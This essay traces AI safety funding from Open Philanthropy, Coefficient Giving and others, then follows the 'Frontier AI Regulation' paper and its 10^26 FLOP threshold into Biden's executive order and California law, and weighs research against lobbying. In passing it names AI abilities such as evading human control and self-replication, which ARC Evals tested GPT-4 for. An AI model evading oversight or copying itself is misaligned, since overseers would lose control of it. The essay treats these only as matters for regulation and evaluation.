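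In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to market 80,000 Hours, $3.1 million to university organizers, and smaller amounts for philosophy courses on longtermism and a debate camp. It was also funding research centres and policy fellowships, so one funder could support a person from a first undergraduate course to a job in Washington.

This doesn't show that the community's beliefs are wrong, since any young field needs recruits and someone to fund them. The money also didn't produce agreement on policy. ControlAI attacked the voluntary safety policies that ARC Evals was promoting, three Epoch researchers left to try to automate all work, and a RAND study made language models look less dangerous. The stronger criticism is that the money influenced which questions people asked. A researcher who thought bias or labour rights mattered more than extinction was free to disagree with Open Philanthropy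 but probably wouldn't get a grant from its AI programme, so disagreements among its grantees are weak evidence about the people it never funded.

Some groups inside the field were also worried. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ran on about $350,000 a year, and its AI research depended on a single private donor. In 2022 it published a statement defending a diversity of views among people who study catastrophic risk. In another statement that year, written after FTX collapsed, it said organizations should examine a funder's merits before taking its money.

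In 2023 Open Philanthropy began to separate itself from EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, and two Open Philanthropy employees stepped down or planned to step down as chairs of EA Funds' grantmaking committees, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. Open Philanthropy also put $5 million into a $20 million AI safety programme at the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of computer science research. The foundation chooses grantees through its own process.

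Berger argued that it was increasingly wrong to think of Open Philanthropy as a single, top-down funder, because other donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. This argument is weak for AI, because most of the $300 million or more that outside donors had given on Open Philanthropy's advice went to global health, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

### Philanthropic money and company money

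The obvious alternative to foundation money was money from AI companies, which have a much more direct interest in the results. A company that funds a study of licensing may lose business if the study recommends licensing. GovAI, IAPS, METR and the Future of Life Institute all refused donations from AI companies for reasons like this, and most of them could do so because Open Philanthropy, Tallinn or Buterin funded them instead. On this view, the organizations had to rely on a few large donors to stay independent of the industry.

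Companies mostly paid for safety work by employing researchers directly. The *Overview* estimates that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on it around 2023 (range $19–54 million). It multiplies the estimated size of each safety team by typical salaries and roughly doubles the result to cover other costs. The companies' grants to outsiders were smaller. A fund backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started with $10 million in October 2023, and OpenAI announced another $10 million for technical research that December. Little of this money was for policy research.

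Philanthropic and company funding aren't fully separate, because some of the philanthropists own parts of the companies. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India. That was a little over 2% of the about $21 billion that he and Tuna had between his personal fortune and Good Ventures. They had moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple can't profit from it personally, but the conflict remains because their philanthropy will have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

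### The funding picture in 2026

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name reflected its aim of helping more donors, and it now advises large donors free of charge. The increase in its own spending has mattered more for AI safety than the name. The table gives estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which describes many of them as best guesses.

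| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the *Bulletin*'s smaller funders included, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from just over 70% to about 56%, even though its giving would more than double. Some money appears twice in these totals, and the forecasts could easily be wrong. The figure for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, is double what it moved in the first half of the year.

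Tallinn has become a relatively small funder, though he has not reduced his giving. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports that he made $51 million of grants in 2024, the last year of his pledge. So many groups now compete for his fund's money that it has begun to offer matching pledges, like the one IAPS received, to encourage applicants to raise money elsewhere.

The OpenAI Foundation is the most important newcomer. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and planned to give away at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It gave only $7.6 million in 2024. Much of the new money is for health, and the foundation's "AI resilience" programme, run by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes biosecurity and the safety of young users as well as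 AI models. A policy group that took the foundation's money would have a far more serious conflict of interest than one funded by Moskovitz, because almost all of the foundation's wealth depends on a single AI company.

Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a new wave of giving, which she put at $40 billion a year, depended on two AI companies listing on the stock market. This is more than 20 times the *Bulletin*'s total for AI safety in 2026, so it presumably includes giving to many other causes. Stan's example of a current grantee was Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

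Coefficient Giving holds AI and biosecurity investments, and has promised future equity from them to the Against Malaria Foundation (Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026)). A fall in AI companies' value could now reduce the budgets of the groups that watch those companies, much as the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange did in 2022. The strict laws that some of these groups are asking for could have the same effect if investors thought they would hurt profits.

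## One proposal followed from paper to executive order

In July 2023 a group of 24 researchers, company employees and lawyers proposed special legal duties for developers of the most capable AI models. They suggested using training compute to identify those models. Less than four months later, President Biden ordered developers to report on models above a compute threshold that the group had mentioned. Several of the community's organizations seem to have contributed to this rule, but the evidence is much stronger for some contributions than for others.

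### The authors

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a new biological weapon or to evade human control. The table counts each author once, under the first affiliation on the paper.

| Type of employer | Authors | Employers |
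|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other non-profits | 9 | GovAI (3), Brookings Institution, CLTR, Center for a New American Security, Centre for International Governance Innovation, Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, Collective Intelligence Project |
| AI companies | 7 | OpenAI (3), Google DeepMind (2), Microsoft, Cohere's research lab |
| Universities | 6 | Toronto (2), Harvard (2), Cambridge, Washington |
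| Law firm | 2 | Akin Gump |

Two of the university authors also had ties to OpenAI. Gillian Hadfield of Toronto listed OpenAI as another affiliation, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. In all, nine of the 24 authors had a connection to an AI company.

Three of the six lead authors, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Jess Whittlestone of CLTR, had written the AI chapter of *Future Proof* together in 2021. None of that chapter's recommendations would have restricted an AI company. Two years later, they wanted governments to consider requiring companies to get a licence. Luke Muehlhauser, who had worried in 2020 that regulation might do more harm than good, gave feedback on the new paper.

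### Standards, reporting and compliance

Many proposals at the time would have regulated AI according to where people used it, with stricter rules for areas such as policing. Anderljung and colleagues thought this would miss some of the worst risks. A developer may not know everything its model can do, because new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow and users discover more after release. Users also find ways around safeguards. And models can spread beyond anyone's control, in which case rules for police departments would not stop a criminal who had downloaded a dangerous one. In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

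The authors therefore wanted rules for developers, with three building blocks:

- **Standards:** Companies, outside experts and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law. At a minimum, developers would test for dangerous abilities, bring in outside experts, base release decisions on the results and keep monitoring models after release.
- **Reporting to regulators:** Governments would collect information through voluntary or compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
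- **Compliance:** The options ranged from voluntary certificates to a regulator that could fine companies, and finally to licences.

A licence to release a model would work like the approval of a new drug. The paper also discussed a licence to develop one, because a model could be stolen before release and companies often use new models internally first. It compared this to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and to the Federal Select Agent Program, the system for dangerous pathogens that IAPS also studied.

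They argued firmly for government intervention but only conditionally for licensing. They thought only the riskiest activities would justify it, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary for GovAI's website, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed whether licensing was "warranted and feasible right now" as an open question.

### Where the 10²⁶ figure came from

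The paper did not recommend a particular threshold. It gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example in a footnote and again in an appendix, where it stated that "we do not have a definite recommendation".

They chose 10²⁶ FLOP as an example, which probably exceeded the training compute of every existing model. It was about five times Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using published data on computing costs, including Epoch's, they calculated that this much compute would cost nearly $100 million or more. Universities and small companies would therefore be exempt.

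The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can tell before training whether the rule will apply, because they plan their computing budgets carefully, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. Compute also correlates roughly with a model's abilities and with how much its developer can afford to spend on safety.

A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2025, and the rule would no longer cover it. The paper proposed a formula that would lower the threshold as models became more efficient.

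They also noticed a loophole. A company could openly release a model trained with compute just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it further until the total exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. One remedy was to set minimal conditions on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

The definition of "frontier" was still unsettled that autumn. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by Helen Toner and Tim Fist, compared a definition based on the most advanced models of the day with one based on danger. The first definition changes as the technology improves, while the second would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. The piece called Anderljung and colleagues' paper the main existing proposal for frontier AI regulation. This was not an independent judgment, since Fist had co-written that paper and Toner had given feedback on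 it.

### From the paper to the White House

The table separates what organizations are known to have done from the effect they may have had. "Documented" means a published text or the organization itself confirms the contribution, and "reported" means the evidence is mainly a journalist's account.

| Organization | Contribution | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that it affected the order |
|---|---|---|---|
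| Epoch | Data behind the paper's cost calculation | Documented | Inferred |
| GovAI, OpenAI and the other authors' employers | The paper, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example | Documented | Inferred from the matching number |
| GovAI | Responses to two government consultations | Documented | Inferred |
| ARC Evals | Tests of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself | Documented | Inferred from a similar item in the order |
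| RAND | Recommendations and draft text for the order | Recommendations documented; "substantial" drafts reported | Reported for the section with the reporting rule |

Witnesses cited the paper in testimony to both the House and the Senate, according to GovAI. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited it in the Senate in late July, less than three weeks after it came out. The House testimony seems to date from December, too late to influence the order.

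GovAI also answered requests for advice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department. The order later put the Commerce Department in charge of the reporting rule, but nothing in GovAI's list of its policy work shows that officials took the rule from its responses.

Some of the same people worked on several of these contributions. Anderljung and Jonas Schuett both helped write the paper and worked on both consultation responses. Lennart Heim, who had helped found Epoch and later joined RAND, also worked on both responses and gave feedback on the paper. This overlap shows how an idea could pass from one organization to another, and it makes it hard to say which organization deserves the credit.

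The paper probably helped make 10²⁶ the obvious choice, but this is an inference from the matching number. 10²⁶ is also the first round power of ten above the estimates for GPT-4, so an official who looked at the same data could have chosen it independently. The order also set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which Anderljung and colleagues had not proposed. They had deliberately excluded specialized models and thought narrower laws would suit such models better, so the officials must have had other advice or ideas of their own.

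Biden's order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. GovAI researchers had worked on checks of this kind, and GovAI noted that the US government was exploring them. But the order built on one from January 2021 about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which came before GovAI's paper, so the similarity alone doesn't show that GovAI influenced the rule.

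### Reporting without a licence

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models above the threshold. The companies had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept the weights safe
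- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful

Until the standards institute NIST wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to include any test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication. ARC Evals had looked for self-replication in GPT-4.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The rule applied to machines in one data centre, linked by fast connections, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take just under 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about 39 days at the 30% utilization rate that Epoch suggested for language models. The government would therefore learn about any site powerful enough to train a covered model within weeks. All these thresholds were temporary,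 and the Commerce Department could replace them.

The order adopted the paper's proposal for compulsory reporting but did not adopt licensing. It began some of the work on standards by asking NIST for guidelines within 270 days. Under the reporting rule, a company could tell the government that its model had done badly on a safety test and release the model anyway. The order asked for the results of tests a company had carried out, so before NIST's guidance, a company that had run no tests would have had no results to report.

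The president's legal powers probably explain much of this difference. Biden demanded the information under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. A new licensing system would almost certainly have needed a law from Congress, which had not passed Senator Blumenthal's licensing plan. The lack of licences in the order is therefore weak evidence that the White House had considered and rejected them.

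It is also unclear whether any general-purpose model finished training above the threshold while the order was in force. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and it came out in February 2025, after the order was revoked. But the rule also covered planned training, so xAI would presumably have had to report on Grok-3 well before its release. The threshold was therefore reasonable for an early warning system.

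### The objection to company co-authors

AI companies had helped write a proposal for their own regulation, which raised the worry that they would benefit from it. Two of the three people credited in the paper with a significant part in the writing and research, Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. OpenAI also released the paper as one of its own publications, *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for licensing in the Senate less than two months earlier. Critics such as Deborah Raji thought licences would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors.

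"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged much of this. It warned that licensing could concentrate power in a few companies, and that a regulator might come to favour the industry if it relied on companies for expertise. It suggested using independent experts, consulting many interest groups, making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated, and helping smaller developers with the cost of compliance. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager said company employees brought special expertise, but they called suspicion of bias "healthy" and asked readers to challenge the paper's arguments in public.

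This answer is candid but incomplete. Readers can see where the authors worked, but not which proposals the company employees persuaded the others to weaken or drop. The paper also states that its authors did not necessarily agree with every claim, so it is hard to tell who supported licensing and who merely accepted its inclusion.

The suggested threshold would have exempted small competitors, which counts against the idea that the paper was mainly an attempt to shut them out. But it would also have exempted the models that OpenAI and its rivals were already selling. Some of the minimum standards resembled existing practice, since leading companies already used outside testers. If company employees biased the paper, they probably made it too lenient on current products. One commenter on *Frontier AI regulation*, a LessWrong post about the paper, had expected the authors to agree on something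 stronger.

The order gave companies less of an advantage over newcomers than licences might have, because it made companies hand over information but did not require competitors to get the government's permission to train a model. Despite the company ties, Anderljung and his co-author Anton Korinek later criticized OpenAI in an article for Lawfare, citing the turmoil on its board in late 2023 as an example of why companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

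### Revocation and survival in state law

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. An executive order was attractive in 2023 because it could be issued quickly, without Congress, but a new president could cancel it the same way.

The federal government has not restored the reporting duty. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the release of an order with stricter requirements, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that his administration had briefly considered licences for the most powerful models. The order he signed on 2 June instead set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government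 access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The text in the Federal Register states that the arrangement does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in use in California. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, used it, and so does SB 53, which he signed a year later. Like Biden's order, SB 53 requires disclosure but not a licence.

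The fixed number now covers a growing share of the industry. Legislators would have to raise it to keep the rule narrow, but as algorithms improve, they would have to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities. Anderljung and colleagues recognized the second problem in 2023 and suggested an adjustable threshold, but lawmakers copied a simpler, fixed number.

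## How far effort moved from research to lobbying

None of the non-profits known to have contributed to the compute threshold in Biden's executive order was a lobbying group. The community's first dedicated lobbying groups were only a few months old when he signed it. At the end of 2023, the community's research groups still had far more staff and money than its lobbying groups, which suggests that it was not giving up research for politics.

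### Who did what in 2020 and 2023

The table lists the main organizations that performed each function.

| Function | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | FHI (including GovAI), CSER | FHI, CSER, GovAI, Rethink Priorities |
| Policy development | CSET, CSER, GovAI | CSET, CSER, GovAI, IAPS, RAND, CLTR |
| Advice to officials | CSET, CSER | CSET, CSER, CLTR, GovAI, RAND |
| Evaluation of models | none | ARC Evals, Apollo Research, RAND |
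| Data and polling | CSET, GovAI | CSET, GovAI, Epoch, AIPI, Rethink Priorities |
| Placement of staff | CSET and FHI, on a small scale | Horizon, RAND, GovAI |
| Lobbying | no dedicated group; some advocacy by the Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice |
| Public campaigning | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, PauseAI, ControlAI, Encode Justice |

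CLTR may belong in the 2020 column too, since it worked under another name before June 2021.

Lobbying grew alongside research rather than replacing it. No research group from 2020 had turned into a lobbying group by 2023, and GovAI, CSER and CSET were all still publishing. FHI was shrinking, but mainly because Oxford had frozen its hiring. The lobbying came from new groups and from the Future of Life Institute, which had always been the most public of the older ones. A few individuals switched, such as Thomas Larsen, who left technical safety research to start the Center for AI Policy.

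The research groups moved further towards advising policymakers than the table shows. GovAI was giving governments far more advice than in 2020, though most of its output was still research. The Rethink Priorities team had gone from surveying the field's goals to briefing policymakers.

### Staff and spending in 2023

Nobody published totals for the whole community, so any estimate has to combine annual reports, tax filings and lobbying disclosures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund began in July 2023, had two employees, and spent $139,139 of the $718,870 it raised that year, according to Cause IQ's summary of its tax filing. The Center for AI Policy had five or fewer full-time staff for most of its first year. Bordelon's Politico article *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that each group spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023.

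| Organization | Main work | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | research | about 20 | $3.9 million |
| Rethink Priorities' AI governance team | research | 11 | about $1.35 million |
| Epoch | data | 9 (2022) | unknown |
| Apollo Research | evaluation | 8 (at launch) | unknown |
| Future of Life Institute's policy work | advocacy | 6 (2022) | $660,000 (2022) |
| Center for AI Policy | lobbying | 5 or fewer | at least about $100,000 |
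| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | lobbying | 2 | $139,139 |

The Rethink Priorities figure is half of a two-year grant, and the Future of Life Institute's figure covers staff time in Europe and the United States.

On these numbers, the four groups that did research, data or evaluation had 48 staff and the three advocacy groups had at most 13, a ratio of about 3.7 to one. Counting only GovAI and the Rethink Priorities team on the research side lowers the ratio to 2.4 to one. These two spent about $5.25 million, nearly six times as much as the three advocacy groups.

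The estimate omits CSET and RAND, which would add far more money to the research side than PauseAI or Encode Justice would add to the lobbying side. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, though some of this was for training and for work over several years. The community had added lobbying, but research still had most of the staff and an even larger share of the money.

### Beside the companies

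The new groups spent very little on lobbying by Washington standards. A TIME article, reposted by Espiritdescali, puts the Action Fund's lobbying for 2023 at $80,000, somewhat less than Politico's figure. The two groups therefore spent about $180,000 to $200,000 in total. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million, so together they outspent the two groups by at least 200 to one.

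That ratio exaggerates the difference in lobbying on AI, because the companies' totals cover all their lobbying. Raw Story notes that the $55.5 million the five largest technology companies spent in the first nine months of the year also covers all their lobbying, not just lobbying on AI.

Companies that mainly develop AI models are a fairer comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together spent $610,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). Cohere spent $70,000 of that, and the other two spent $540,000 between them. Axios (2023) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. In late 2023, each of the new safety groups was therefore spending at a rate roughly similar to that of a leading AI developer.

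This changed within a year. The three companies raised their spending to $2.71 million in 2024. According to Legis1, the Center for AI Policy reported spending $483,720 from late 2023 to early 2025, which implies only about $300,000 for 2024.

The companies also had many more people. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. The Chamber of Commerce alone had 81, more than ten times the combined staff of the Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy. Most of these lobbyists presumably worked on other subjects too.

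### What the disclosures leave out

Organizations with their own lobbyists don't have to disclose small amounts of spending, as ProPublica explains, and some wrongly include other costs, such as lobbying state governments. The federal forms also leave out foreign lobbying. The Future of Life Institute did more advocacy in Europe than in the United States, so US records would miss most of its advocacy.

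They also omit the work of Horizon's fellows and private advice such as GovAI's memos for British officials. The companies' figures likewise omit events such as Sam Altman's dinner with members of Congress.

The forms also give little information about what a group wanted. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists only one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023. The center's own model bill had no number to list because nobody introduced it. The disclosures are therefore a reasonable guide to how small the new lobbying groups were, but not to how much the community influenced the government.

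### The dispute over researchers and advocates

In his 2025 essays, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy complained that funders neglected advocacy. As evidence, he estimated that American AI governance had 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He got these figures from organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers, and people in government relations or communications as advocates. He divided managers and support staff by what their organizations did, and counted some people as half-time. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers, field-building groups and most professors. He didn't publish the list because many groups preferred a low profile, so readers couldn't easily check his decisions.

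His choice of organizations made little difference to the ratio of researchers to advocates. He excluded his own ten staff, Epoch's 22, and British groups such as GovAI, with 32 research positions, and Apollo, with 20. Including them all gives 276.5 researchers and 65.75 advocates, or 4.2 to one.

The ratio depends more on how one counts researchers who also talk to officials. Green-Lowe found that research still outweighed advocacy by almost three to one if every researcher spent 10% of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional. On his figures, the two would be equal only if researchers spent about 36% of their time on advocacy and were as good at it as full-time advocates. Some people at RAND or IAPS may come close to that, but the whole field is unlikely to.

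A three- or four-to-one ratio of research to advocacy isn't wrong in itself. Green-Lowe objected to it because he thought research helps only by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. In the same way, a surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders but mostly wasted on two. He considered papers about the right compute threshold to be three steps away from changing a developer's incentives, because someone still had to draft a policy, someone else had to promote it, and a government had to adopt it.

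The 10²⁶ threshold counts somewhat against this argument, because a research paper probably helped put it into Biden's order and there was no known lobbying campaign for it. But the order's later revocation supports Green-Lowe's view that advocates should focus on Congress because its laws last longer.

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe argued that waiting for more research was a mistake. He thought the field already knew enough to support some basic rules, such as requiring a developer to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before deploying a billion-dollar model. He said anyone who still doubted that regulation would help should name a specific drawback that might outweigh the benefit. This is fair, though a law's harmful side effects are often hard to identify before it exists.

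One commenter replied that research makes proposals credible, and pointed to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress that had reached the US vice president and had taken far more research than publicity. Green-Lowe answered that it worked as an advocacy document, with a dramatic story at the front and the research on separate pages. Both can be right, since the story would have been easier to dismiss without the research. Another commenter thought the scenario's creators should now spend more time meeting policymakers and less on research. Green-Lowe said he did not mind researchers proposing five to ten times as many ideas as anyone drafted, but objected to their spending five to ten times as long on proposing ideas as was spent on drafting them.

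Others doubted that more lobbyists would help without more technical expertise. A professional lobbyist may know Congress well but have no good answer when an aide asks why programmers can't just give an AI the right goals. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's acknowledged that the center had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise. It did have political experience; Legis1 lists one of its lobbyists as having worked in the House for more than 16 years. People who understood both AI and Congress were scarce, and moving money quickly would not have produced more of them.

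The most serious objection is that counting job titles misses private advice. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, made this point in *lukeprog's quick takes* in a separate discussion of public warnings about AI. He credited most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples of that progress were government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI companies' scaling policies and chip export controls.

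The list is good evidence that private advice can influence agencies and companies, but it includes no act of Congress, so it is little evidence of how to pass the laws Green-Lowe wanted. Muehlhauser also called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, which is partly an argument for more advocacy.

Funders and advocates also disagreed about whether money was the problem. Muehlhauser wrote that millions of dollars were available for right-of-center groups working on catastrophic AI risk, but that his team had found few good opportunities in years of searching. He acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some of this work. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do it. Green-Lowe similarly argued that the main AI safety funders employed almost four people with research backgrounds for every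 expert in political advocacy. This imbalance may explain some of the funders' preference for research, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about his center.

Some readers feared that more advocacy would backfire. One argued that by working with the Biden administration, advocates had created lasting Republican opposition to policies that used to be fairly neutral. Green-Lowe's answer was to insist on co-sponsors from both parties, and he thought it had been careless to push for an executive order that only one party supported. This backlash came mostly from advice to the White House, so it isn't a good reason to prefer private advice to open lobbying.

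### The balance in 2026

Both sides now put far more money into politics, much of it through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts independently supporting or opposing candidates. Technology executives and investors started one with more than $100 million in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. The group, Leading the Future, gets most of its money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It spent heavily against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, before his congressional primary in June 2026, but the ads seem mainly to have made him better known. On the other side, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) linked to a political committee for each party and a bipartisan one, says it has raised $80 million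 (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that, so the whole sum shouldn't be counted as the community's own. Unions and progressive groups also back a smaller committee, the Guardrails Alliance PAC, which spent $250,000 on its first ads, Wimbish reported in The American Prospect. The companies also spent more on ordinary lobbying, reaching $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Research has continued to grow. In 2023 GovAI spent about 20 times what the two new lobbying groups reported spending on lobbying, but Public First Action has now raised nearly seven times what GovAI spent in 2025.
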